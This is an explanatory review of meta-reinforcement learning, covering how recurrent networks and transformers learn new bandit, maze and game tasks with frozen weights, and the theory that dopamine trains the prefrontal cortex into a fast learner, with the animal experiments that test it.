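# Meta-reinforcement learning in recurrent networks and the prefrontal cortex thesis

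## How can a network keep learning after its weights are frozen?

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network on many related tasks until it can learn a new task of the same kind quickly, from reward alone. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, showed that a network trained this way keeps learning after its trainers have stopped changing its weights. Two years later, members of the same group proposed that the brain does something similar. In their account, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, to become a fast learner itself. The result also interests researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, because the training procedure appears to have produced a second learning procedure that nobody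 wrote.

### Weights, activations and memory

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It must balance exploring actions whose results it cannot yet predict against exploiting actions that have been rewarded before. The simplest setting for this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses between several "arms", and it can find out how often an arm gives a reward only by pulling it.

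In most current systems the agent is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights by small amounts over thousands or millions of examples, and afterward they normally stay fixed. The units' momentary activity, called their activations, changes with every input. A plain feedforward network keeps none of this activity for the next input, so with frozen weights it always gives the same response to the same input. A recurrent network feeds its activity at each step into the next. This running activity, called the hidden state, works as a memory, so the response to an input can depend on everything that has happened since the last reset.

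This kind of memory is enough for learning. An agent playing a bandit can count the wins and losses of each arm and pick its next arm by applying a fixed rule to the counts. Its choices improve as the counts build up. If a network's weights encode the rule and its activations hold the counts, the network will get better at the bandit without any change to its weights. Whether training can find such weights is a harder question.

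Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, showed that a recurrent network can keep learning after its weights are frozen if it receives the correct answers. They gave networks a run of examples from one mathematical function, then a run from another function of the same family, and so on. At each step the network received the function's inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, which it needed to identify the function. They tuned the weights across the whole family using backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change to reduce the error.

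With the weights fixed, the error jumped whenever a new function began and soon fell again. The network needed about ten examples for a logical function of two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and 30 to 35 for a quadratic function with six free coefficients. Of the recurrent designs that Younger and colleagues tried, only the LSTM ("long short-term memory") fully succeeded. Its gates control what enters and leaves its memory cells, so it can hold information for a long time. In those cells, they found that the network trained on the sixteen logical functions had given each function its own four-unit binary code. A network trained on a family with three parameters kept three continuous values. The networks stored the identity of the function in their activations, whereas conventional training would have stored it in altered weights.

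### The 2016 training procedure

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, carried this approach, which they credit to Hochreiter's group, from supplied answers over to rewards. A reward carries less information than an answer. It scores the choice that the agent made and gives no hint of what the other options would have paid, so the network has to learn how to explore as well. The procedure runs as follows:

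1. Draw a task at random from a distribution of related tasks, for instance two-armed bandits with different odds.
2. Reset the network's hidden state, so that nothing carries over from the task before.
3. Let the network act for a fixed number of steps (an episode). At each step its input includes its own last action and the reward which that action brought.
4. Adjust the weights so as to raise the total reward, and go back to the start with a fresh task.
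5. After many tasks, freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks, again resetting the hidden state before each one.

The DeepMind group used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, for the adjustment in step four. The network outputs a probability for each possible action (the actor) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic). If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the method shifts the weights to make that action more likely in similar circumstances, and if it turns out worse, less likely. This slow procedure is the outer algorithm. The inner algorithm is whatever procedure the trained network carries out in its activations while its weights are fixed.

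Why should an inner algorithm appear at all? At step *t* the network's choice can depend on the whole history of the episode,

hₜ = (x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. The policy is then a function π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each action in the light of that history. The weights determine the function, and the hidden state carries a digest of the history. Training raises the reward summed over all steps and all episodes. But the task changes from episode to episode, and no label identifies it. A policy that ignores the history can therefore do no better than a fixed compromise between all the tasks. To score higher, the network has to use the early rewards of an episode to narrow down which task it has met, and act on that. Nobody has to add a bonus for learning, since the mixture of tasks already makes learning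 pay.

### What the network learned on bandits

The first experiment used two arms. Each paid 1 with its own probability and otherwise nothing, and the two probabilities came independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. The network had 48 LSTM units. It trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials, or two million pulls, and then faced 300 new episodes with its weights frozen. Wang and colleagues measured its cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm:

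R(T) = Σ [μ⋆ − μ(aₜ)], summed over the trials t = 1, …, T.

Here μ(a) is the expected reward of arm a in the current bandit, and μ⋆ is the expected reward of its best arm. On average, the better of two such arms gives a reward two thirds of the time and a randomly chosen arm half of the time, so an agent that guesses gets about 17 fewer points over 100 trials than one that always chooses the better arm.

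The group compared the network with three hand-designed algorithms for such problems. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm, given the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to arms that it has tried less often. Gittins indices include the value of the information from further pulls, and under standard assumptions they give the optimal policy for independent arms. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins policy. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance. The outer algorithm was still using the rewards to train the weights, so the improvement within an episode depended on the reward reaching the activations.

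These results are averages over the best 5 of 100 runs, each with randomly sampled training settings, so they reflect well-tuned networks rather than typical ones. The group picked the five using half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so lucky test scores do not inflate the averages.

In the next experiment, one arm gave a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Each pull therefore gave information about both arms, which the standard forms of Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use. Networks trained on such pairs did about as well on them as the Gittins policy, and better than the network trained on independent arms. On independent arms, they did worse than that network.

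The same habit helps when the arms mirror each other and hurts when they are independent. Suppose that one arm has given a reward on seven of its first ten pulls. If the arms mirror each other, the other one probably gives a reward about three times in ten, so there is no point in trying it. If they are independent, the untried arm has one chance in three of being the better one, so it is worth a few pulls. Those pulls would not have helped a network trained only on mirrored pairs, so it had no need to learn to make them. Its inner algorithm is efficient because it builds in an assumption about the tasks, and it does worse when that assumption fails. The networks could still handle some tasks that differed from their training. Those trained on easy pairs, with reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, did about as well on hard pairs, at 0.4 and 0.6, as networks trained on the hard pairs. Training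 only on hard pairs transferred poorly.

A third experiment, unlike the first two, forces the agent to give up reward for information. It has eleven arms and episodes of five trials. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The target's position changes with every episode. The eleventh arm pays only between 0.1 and 1, but its payout encodes the target's position, so a payout of 0.2 means that the second arm is the target.

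The best strategy over five trials is to pull the eleventh arm first and the target from then on, even though the eleventh arm pays only 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a blind pull on any of the others. This strategy collects 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent that tries the ten other arms one by one, and stays with the target once it has found it, averages 11. It has a one in ten chance of finding the target on each of the five pulls, which gives totals of 25, 21, 17, 13 or 9 points, and in the remaining half of all episodes it never finds the target and collects 5. The trained network used the best strategy, while Thompson sampling searched through the possible targets. Wang and colleagues then moved on to a bandit with drifting odds, a two-step decision task and a visual task adapted from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, all of which bear on the brain theory.

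### Memory across episodes

Duan, Schulman and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI reached nearly the same design at the same time in *RL²* (2016). The title refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a fast one. A task could consist of several episodes, such as repeated runs through one maze, and the network kept its hidden state between episodes, losing it only when the task changed. Because training maximised the reward over the whole series, exploring in the first run could increase the reward in the second.

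In the maze experiment, the network saw only the view from inside the maze and trained on small mazes, with two attempts at each. In new small mazes, the network from the best training run took an average of 52 steps to reach the target on its first attempt and 39 on its second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, it averaged 180 and 152. Sometimes the network lost track of the target's position and had to search for it again. Performance also varied greatly with the random starting values of the weights.

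Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits with independent arms and found where its performance began to weaken. The table gives the average total reward with 50 arms.

| Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins indices | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

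The network matched or beat every other method with few pulls, but fell clearly behind the Gittins policy with 500 pulls. To find the cause, the group trained the same architecture to imitate recorded Gittins play instead of training it on reward, and it then performed as well as the Gittins policy. The network could therefore implement the better algorithm, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

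### How well the effect scales

The same weakness showed up on a larger scale five years later. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) described a video game for testing meta-learning, which several of the 2016 researchers helped to build, and reported the first results from it. The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The potions' rules stay the same for an episode of ten rounds and then change. There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, but all share certain regularities; for example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects. An agent that had learned these regularities would experiment in the first round and waste few potions afterwards.

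Two of DeepMind's strong agents of the time trained on more than four million episodes. The LSTM agent scored 140 points per episode and the transformer agent scored 156. Dipping stones at random until they reached top value scored 146, and an ideal player that reasons perfectly from the evidence scored 284. The transformer agent scored 155 on a version without graphics, so the graphics did not explain its low score. The ideal player could have deduced the rules from the results of the transformer agent's moves, but the agent used as many potions in the last round as in the first.

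At least in the version without graphics, the agent's score approached that of the ideal player once it was also trained to predict simple facts about the scene, such as how many stones and potions of each kind were present. As with the imitation of Gittins play, the architecture was adequate, but training on reward alone worked poorly. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports a significant improvement on this version, using a method that plans ahead explicitly.

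In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used meta-reinforcement learning to train a transformer agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. With its weights fixed, AdA improved over repeated attempts on more than 80% of unfamiliar test tasks. On 30 tasks the team designed by hand, it improved about as fast as human players, although people solved a few that it could not, including one that required using an object as a tool.

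A plain recurrent network the same size as AdA's transformer failed to adapt in this world. Adding an attention mechanism, which gives the network access to stored activations, recovered most of the transformer's performance. Choosing training tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability worked far better than choosing them at random, and larger models, longer memories and a bigger pool of tasks all helped. The Adaptive Agents Team used one random seed for each comparison, on the grounds that seeds made little difference. The 2016 approach does scale, but with a different memory and a good deal of added engineering.

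Most later work is called in-context reinforcement learning and uses transformers. At each step, a transformer can read the record of earlier actions and rewards in its context, so it does not need to compress the past into a hidden state. The context grows while the weights stay fixed. Many of these systems, however, do not acquire this ability by training on reward. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two common training methods. One trains the transformer to imitate the recorded learning history of another algorithm, and the other trains it to predict the best action, which the trainers supply. Both are closer to the 2001 work, which trained on supplied answers, than to the 2016 work, which trained on reward. On bandit problems, the resulting choices can closely match those of Thompson sampling, even though the models fail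 statistical tests of whether they follow the same Bayesian procedure.

Such models can fail completely outside the conditions they were trained in. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), models built on either recipe scored near zero or below when they had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar layouts. When only the partners were new, a longer context did not consistently improve performance. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents a milder problem in simple grid worlds, where standard methods often returned to low-scoring episodes when they should have been improving.

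The closest descendants of the 2016 experiments are now language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters on up to three successive attempts at each task, and credited early attempts with rewards that came later. Between attempts the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, so part of its memory was plain text. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, success rates were 11 percentage points higher on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to settings with several agents and reports gains over earlier methods.

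Some language models seem to learn from reward without being trained to do so. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 arithmetic puzzles with 50 attempts at each, and each time showed it all its earlier attempts with a numerical score for each step. It solved 90% of the puzzles at some point in the 50 attempts, against 49% when the researchers sampled independent answers and kept the best. Performance dropped when they removed the scores or showed the model only its last three attempts. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself, so on this puzzle it was relying partly on its own judgement rather than on outside information. *Reward Is Enough* also notes that in earlier work on bandit problems, language models often needed special help and still fell short of standard algorithms. A network of 48 LSTM units had beaten two of those algorithms in 2016.

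## What does the theory say that dopamine and the prefrontal cortex do?

Neuroscientists explain learning from reward with much the same mathematics that engineers use to train reinforcement learning agents. In the standard theory, brief rises and dips in dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the gap between what an animal gets and what it expected. The error at step *t* is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

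where r is the reward, V is the predicted value of the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error strengthens the synapses (connections between neurons) that led to the action, especially in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The animal then becomes more likely to repeat the action. This kind of learning is model-free: it repeats what brought reward and uses no knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes.

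*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick with five co-authors, starts from two groups of findings that fit this theory badly. In the first, recordings show that neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep track of recent choices and rewards, combine them into a current value for each option, and signal the next choice. These are the steps of a reinforcement learning algorithm, carried out in neural activity, so the brain would have two complete systems for the same job. The second group conflicts with a popular explanation for this, that dopamine handles model-free learning while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. Dopamine signals also reflect the structure of the task, which a model-free learner should not have access to.

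### Three premises and a conclusion

The theory rests on three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network together with the parts of the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the thalamus that connect to it. This "prefrontal network" receives perceptual information along with news of recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
2. Dopamine carries reward prediction errors, which adjust the synapses of this network by model-free reinforcement learning.
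3. Animals face a series of related tasks, not one task in isolation.

Earlier research supported each of the three premises. Wang and colleagues added the observation that together the premises match the 2016 training setup, with synapses as the weights and dopamine as the outer algorithm's error signal. If all three hold, dopamine should train the prefrontal network slowly, over many tasks, and most of the fast learning within a task should happen in the network's activity.

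The theory explains both puzzles. Prefrontal activity looks like a reinforcement learning algorithm because dopamine has trained the prefrontal network to implement one. Dopamine reflects task structure because the predictions in its error signal (the V terms above) come from the prefrontal network, which has learned that structure.

The second premise is the weakest, at least as the simulations implement it. The simulations train the network by backpropagation through time, which covers 100 to 300 steps of its activity and gives every weight its own correction. On the standard account, dopamine broadcasts one error signal to many synapses at once. Several of the same researchers acknowledge in a later review, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020), that nobody has settled how the brain might implement backpropagation, or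 whether it does, though they point to some proposals. The simulations therefore show what a network can become under a very capable training method, but not whether dopamine could train a real prefrontal cortex as well.

The choice of an LSTM is less of a worry. Some theories of the prefrontal cortex give it gates that control what enters and leaves working memory, and Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, note the strong resemblance to an LSTM. But the resemblance is poor evidence for the meta-reinforcement learning theory, because LSTMs inspired one of the main gating theories. Wang and colleagues say that the effect needs only recurrence and no particular kind of gate.

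### Choice histories and changing odds

The group tested the theory by simulating six published experiments. For each, they trained a network on a version of the task, froze its weights, and compared its behaviour and activity with the animal or human data. They looked for the same qualitative patterns and did not tune the model to match the numbers. This kept them from overfitting a flexible model, but it is a lenient test because quite different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

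In the first simulation, the network chose between two options, each of which became more likely to give a reward the longer the network went without choosing it. A good strategy is to choose each option roughly in proportion to the reward it yields. Monkeys do this in similar tasks, and so did the network, even with reward odds that the researchers had held back from training. Its units encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex do. The value signal is more interesting than the other two because the network had to compute it, whereas it receives its last choice and reward as inputs.

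The second simulation concerns the learning rate, which is how far a new result shifts an existing estimate. In the simplest rule,

V ← V + α(r − V),

the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. A high α makes the estimate follow the last few results, and a low α averages over many. When the odds are steady, a low rate is better because it smooths out luck. When they change often, old results soon become misleading and a higher rate is better. Timothy Behrens and colleagues had found that people raise their learning rate when the odds become volatile. They also found that activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, follows the volatility.

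Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials in which the volatility (how often the odds switched) changed. In the test, the odds stayed fixed for 100 trials and switched every 25 trials for the other 100, in either order. The learning rate inferred from the network's choices was higher in the volatile half, and 37% of the units tracked the volatility. Suppressing the two units that tracked it most closely lowered the inferred learning rate, so these units helped to control the rate.

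The outer algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, and the paper stresses that the inner rates were orders of magnitude larger. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while the inner rate sets how far an estimate moves as a fraction of the error. The stronger evidence is that the inner rate rose and fell while the outer algorithm was switched off.

Wang and colleagues had already tested a network on a similar bandit task in 2016. Their network had lower regret than Thompson sampling, UCB and the simple rule above with the best single value of α, which was 0.5. Even with a variable α, the rule did not describe the network's choices exactly. The "learning rate" of the inner algorithm therefore summarises its behaviour and need not correspond to any single quantity inside the network.

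Earlier theories proposed special mechanisms for adjusting the learning rate. Here the adjustment appears without one, because the training tasks differed in volatility and a network that responded to this difference received more reward. But the explanation assumes that the training episodes can stand in for people's experience of stable and unstable situations before the experiment, and nobody has measured that experience.

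The volatility signal in people comes from the cingulate cortex, while the choice signals in monkeys come from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Most of the simulations represent all of these regions with one fully connected set of units, so they can show that the signals would arise but cannot explain why they arise in different places. Wang and colleagues describe explaining this difference as an important next step for the theory.

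### Dopamine signals that reflect inference

In the third experiment, either a left or a right target gave a monkey juice, and the two swapped roles from time to time. If the left target stopped giving juice, a model-free learner would have to try the right target before raising its value. But Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target the first time it appeared after a swap, as though the animals had inferred its new value.

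The network's prediction errors showed the same effect. Its activity at the start of each trial represented which target was being rewarded, and this flipped after a single surprising result. The value estimate comes from that activity, so the prediction error changed too. The match is imperfect, because the monkeys' dopamine responses were weaker for inferred values than for experienced ones, while the network's prediction errors were not. In other monkeys, recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, matched the model more closely.

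### Model-based choices from model-free training

The two-step task is the most important of the six for the theory, and the most disputed. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed it to separate model-free from model-based choice. In the version Wang and colleagues used in 2018, each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and to S2 otherwise, and A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The payoffs have a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial.

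Trials with an uncommon transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose that the player chooses A1, lands in S2 through an uncommon transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A1 again. A model-based learner treats the reward as evidence that S2 is the good state and uses the fact that A2 leads there more often. If S2 is the good state, A2 gives a reward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and A1 only 26%, so the model-based learner switches to A2. The predictions reverse when an uncommon transition brings no reward.

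| Last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

After being trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, the network with frozen weights showed the same model-based pattern as rats in an experiment by Kevin Miller and colleagues. Sandbrink and Summerfield call such results striking because the outer algorithm that trained the network was entirely model-free. If the brain works the same way, model-based behaviour does not need its own training system.

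The network's prediction errors were also model-based. Wang and colleagues calculated the errors that a model-based and a model-free algorithm would have made on the same trials. The model-based errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's errors. Because the two kinds of error partly overlap, the researchers also tested the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors did not account for, and it explained essentially none of the variance (r² = 0.0000006). These figures come from one of the eight trained networks.

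The result helps to explain the second puzzle, because Daw and colleagues had earlier found signs of model-based errors in the human striatum. But the network may be too model-based, since it behaved in a purely model-based way and the people in that experiment did not. The paper leaves open how the theory should account for evidence that brains also have a model-free system.

There is a deeper difficulty, which was known before either DeepMind paper appeared. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, showed by simulation that a player can produce the model-based pattern without planning at all. They described two such strategies:

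- **Reward as cue.** The player treats the last result as a signal for the next choice. After a reward in S1 it picks A1, after a reward in S2 it picks A2, and after a failure in either state it does the opposite. These four habits stay correct when the payoffs switch.
- **Latent state.** The player uses the results of many trials to estimate which of the two states is currently the good one, and has a fixed habit for each case. It never works out where an action will lead.

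The risk depends on how researchers set up the task. In the original version for humans, Akam and colleagues found that planning gave almost no advantage, with simulated model-based and model-free players both winning about 56% of the time. In a simpler version with clearer odds, the model-based player won 65% of the time and the model-free player 59%. But clearer odds also make the shortcuts easier to discover, and the latent-state player did about as well as the model-based one. Human participants usually play about 200 trials after someone has explained the rules, so they have little opportunity to develop these shortcuts. The DeepMind network had a million training trials on a version with even clearer odds, and researchers could not explain the rules to it.

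The 2018 paper addresses this by analyzing how choices depend on several past trials. A player who uses the last reward as a cue responds only to the most recent trial, but the network's and the rats' choices depended on results from several trials back, with a gradually weakening influence. This rules out the first shortcut but not the second, because a latent-state player also combines evidence over many trials and produces nearly the same pattern of choices. When the group fitted both strategies to the network's choices, the two did about equally well.

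The matching prediction errors do not settle the question either. The model-based algorithm used for comparison also kept a running estimate of which state was the good one, and a latent-state player with the same estimate could produce much the same predictions and prediction errors. In 2016, Wang and colleagues said they suspected their own network worked in roughly this way, as a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation.

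The group therefore built a harder test. A network moved through a map of 32 locations whose connections never changed, while the rewards at the locations changed in every episode. It could see the new rewards and had five steps to process them before it moved. More than a billion arrangements of rewards were possible, so it could not have memorised an answer for each. On arrangements it had never seen, the network performed almost as well as possible, and its predictions of future reward improved during the five steps. Networks of this kind can evidently learn something like planning when a task demands it. This does not show that the network in the two-step task was planning, since a habit was enough for that task.

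A better version of the two-step task would make the habit useless. Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally reversing which action usually leads to which state, so that a fixed link between the good state and the right action no longer holds. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes an animal experiment with these reversals.

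Standard categories such as model-free and model-based learning may also be too coarse to describe how animals choose. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted networks of a few units to the choices of individual animals, including rats and mice in two-step tasks. The networks predicted these choices better than any of over 30 standard models, including model-free, model-based and Bayesian ones. A network that behaves exactly like one textbook algorithm may therefore not be a good model of a rat's behavior.

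### Learning from one trial

Harry Harlow's experiment from the 1940s tests the theory on problems with new content. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. He kept the same pair for six trials, changing the objects' positions at random, and then replaced both objects. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. With practice they needed only one trial per pair. Their first choice was a guess, but from the second trial on they chose correctly, whether or not the guess had been right.

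The DeepMind version replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent saw only pixels and had to turn its view toward a central cross and then toward one of two images. It gained 1 point for choosing the rewarded image and lost 1 point for choosing the other. In tests with frozen weights and images it had never seen, a successful network guessed on the first trial and was almost always right afterward. It performed the same way after training on a variant in which the unrewarded image was new on every trial. This is good evidence of an inner algorithm, because the weights could not have contained the answer for an unseen image.

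This training can produce one-trial learning, but it often does not. In the 2018 experiment, 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves average only those 14. In the 2016 experiment, which used ten trials per pair, 26% of runs with a single LSTM reached top performance under the best training settings, and stacking one LSTM on another raised this to 43%. Runs with the same architecture and settings differed only in their random seeds, which set things like the initial weights.

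Training was slow even when it worked. The successful networks took a median of 3,413 episodes to learn to handle the images and keep the agent's view on the screen, then a median of 4,875 more to go from chance to their best performance. Harlow's monkeys needed only a few hundred pairs of objects. The comparison is unfair to the network because the monkeys could already see and had a lifetime of experience, but a theory in which dopamine does the slow training still has to explain how it does so with so few examples.

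### Dopamine as a source of information

The last simulation gives dopamine a second role. An inner algorithm needs information about recent rewards, which could reach the prefrontal network through the senses, for instance as the taste of juice. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine could also carry this information, so the same signal would change synapses slowly and influence the network's activity immediately. When they gave the network prediction errors as input instead of rewards, it behaved much as before on the other five tasks.

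This suggests a new interpretation of experiments with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch selected neurons on or off. Colin Stopper and colleagues let rats choose between a lever with a small certain reward and one with a large uncertain reward. When the researchers blocked dopamine as a lever delivered its reward, the rats came to choose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more. According to the standard theory, these false signals change the rats' preferences by altering synapses.

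In the simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 1, and the risky option gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%, for an average of 0.5 or 2. To imitate the light pulses, the researchers raised or lowered the prediction error that entered the part of the network that chose actions. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had. Its weights were frozen, so the shift came from the inner algorithm, which had received false information about its rewards.

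Both explanations predict the same change in behaviour, so this result does not show which is right. They differ over how quickly synapses must change. In the standard theory, dopamine must change them fast enough to affect the next few choices, and in 2018 the group knew of no direct evidence that brief dopamine signals can do that. In the group's own theory, synapses need to change only over the longer period in which an animal learns how a kind of task works. Experimenters can test the two theories by blocking synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex at different stages of training.

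## Have animal and human experiments supported the theory?

Animal experiments could refute two predictions of the 2018 paper. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network, disrupting dopamine while an animal first learns a kind of task should stop model-based behaviour from emerging. If dopamine neurons get information about task structure from the prefrontal network, inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum that work with it, should remove the model-based part of the neurons' signals.

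Most later experiments test something narrower. The theory combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

- Fast learning within a task takes place in prefrontal activity.
- Slow changes to prefrontal synapses build the circuit that does the fast learning.
- Dopamine directs those slow changes.

The most direct experiment so far supports the theory's claims about neural activity and synapses, at least for one brain region and one task. The evidence on dopamine's role is much weaker, and some of it suggests that a different signal trains the network.

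### Blocking synaptic change

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues blocked synaptic change in mice at different stages of training. The mice chose between a left and a right water spout. On each trial, the apparatus added water to one spout with a probability of 60% and to the other with a probability of 10%, or used probabilities of 52.5% and 17.5%. The better side switched every 60 to 80 trials without a signal, and water stayed on a spout until the mouse collected it. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to use the results of recent trials to follow the better spout.

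The researchers also trained five recurrent networks on the task. Each network had 100 plain units instead of LSTM units, and its weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials. The networks' strategy differed somewhat from that of the mice. The networks learned that a neglected spout becomes more likely to hold water and alternated between the spouts to exploit this, which the mice did not do.

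To block synaptic change, the researchers used paAIP2, a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII to strengthen, but inhibiting it leaves earlier strengthening intact. Five mice produced paAIP2 in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, and five littermates produced only a fluorescent marker. Both groups received three seconds of light after every choice for 30 sessions.

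The groups chose the better spout equally often at the start of training (P = 0.95). In the middle and late sessions, the treated mice did worse (P < 0.0001 for each period), and they took longer to settle on a stable way of using past rewards. The block delayed learning but did not prevent it. Perhaps the light missed some synapses, or other regions can do part of the training.

A P value measures how surprising a difference would be if the treatment did nothing, not how large it is. These very small values come from many sessions with only ten animals. The methods section describes a statistical model for this comparison with no term for individual mice, but the figure legend describes one that has it. If the analysis left that term out, the P values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

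Another five mice learned the task normally and received the blocking light only as experts, on ten of twenty days. Their performance and their use of past rewards did not detectably change. In six other experts, the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex itself on about 13% of trials, starting half a second into the gap between trials and ending at the next choice. On those trials, past rewards lost most of their influence on the choice (P = 0.0008). The mice fell back on a preference for one side that was unrelated to recent rewards, and their choices did not become more random. The same light had no significant effect on five control mice.

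The theory predicts this pattern, because it holds that the slow improvement needs synaptic change and the fast learning needs activity. But the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after the silencing. If the record of recent rewards existed only in orbitofrontal activity, several seconds of silencing should have erased it, as resetting the hidden state does in a network. A copy must have survived, either in neurons that the light failed to silence or elsewhere in the brain.

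The theory allows for a copy outside the orbitofrontal cortex, because its prefrontal network extends well beyond that region. But if such a copy exists, the experiment no longer shows that all the fast learning depends on neural activity rather than synaptic changes. Synapses outside the orbitofrontal cortex could still change from trial to trial, and Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that paAIP2 does not block every form of plasticity inside it.

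Synaptic change may also contribute more directly to other tasks. The review *Long-term memory, synaptic plasticity and dopamine in rodent medial prefrontal cortex* lists several in which performance depends on plasticity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region. In one, rodents must learn by trial and error that a maze now rewards a different strategy. This looks much like the fast learning that the theory attributes to neural activity.

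### How prefrontal activity changes with training

If slow training builds a new inner algorithm, the same reward should affect prefrontal activity differently after training. Hattori and colleagues followed groups of neurons in seven mice and found that signals for the value of the last choice and for the combined value of both spouts grew stronger over training. The way the neurons encoded value also became more stable from session to session, as did the animals' behaviour. The signal for the difference in value between the spouts, which should drive the choice, grew in the networks but not significantly in the mice.

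In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific change. Four rats searched a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. The rats first spent one to two weeks learning which patches were most rewarding. The researchers then changed the task so that a patch's ports became less likely to give a reward while the rat stayed there, and recovered only when it went to another patch. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under these conditions, while probes recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex. The group excluded a fifth rat, which had been trained differently and whose choices their behavioural model fitted poorly.

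At first the rats usually stayed in a patch until it ran out. After several days they would leave the best patch, visit a worse one briefly, and return to the best one even if the visit had brought a reward. An animal that only repeats what was recently rewarded would not usually do this. The researchers fitted a model of choice with a depletion factor, where 1 means the animal ignores depletion. The fitted factor fell from close to 1 to near the true value of 0.8.

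On average, single neurons encoded value and task structure as strongly in early sessions as in late ones, but the combined activity of the population changed. From this activity, the researchers decoded the value of leaving the current patch. Early in training, a reward on entering a patch lowered this value. Late in training, the value rose even after a reward, as it should if the rat expects the patch to run down. In three of the four rats, the value also came to drop more sharply when the animal entered a new patch, before it knew whether there was a reward. This suggests that the rats had learned to expect the patch to have recovered.

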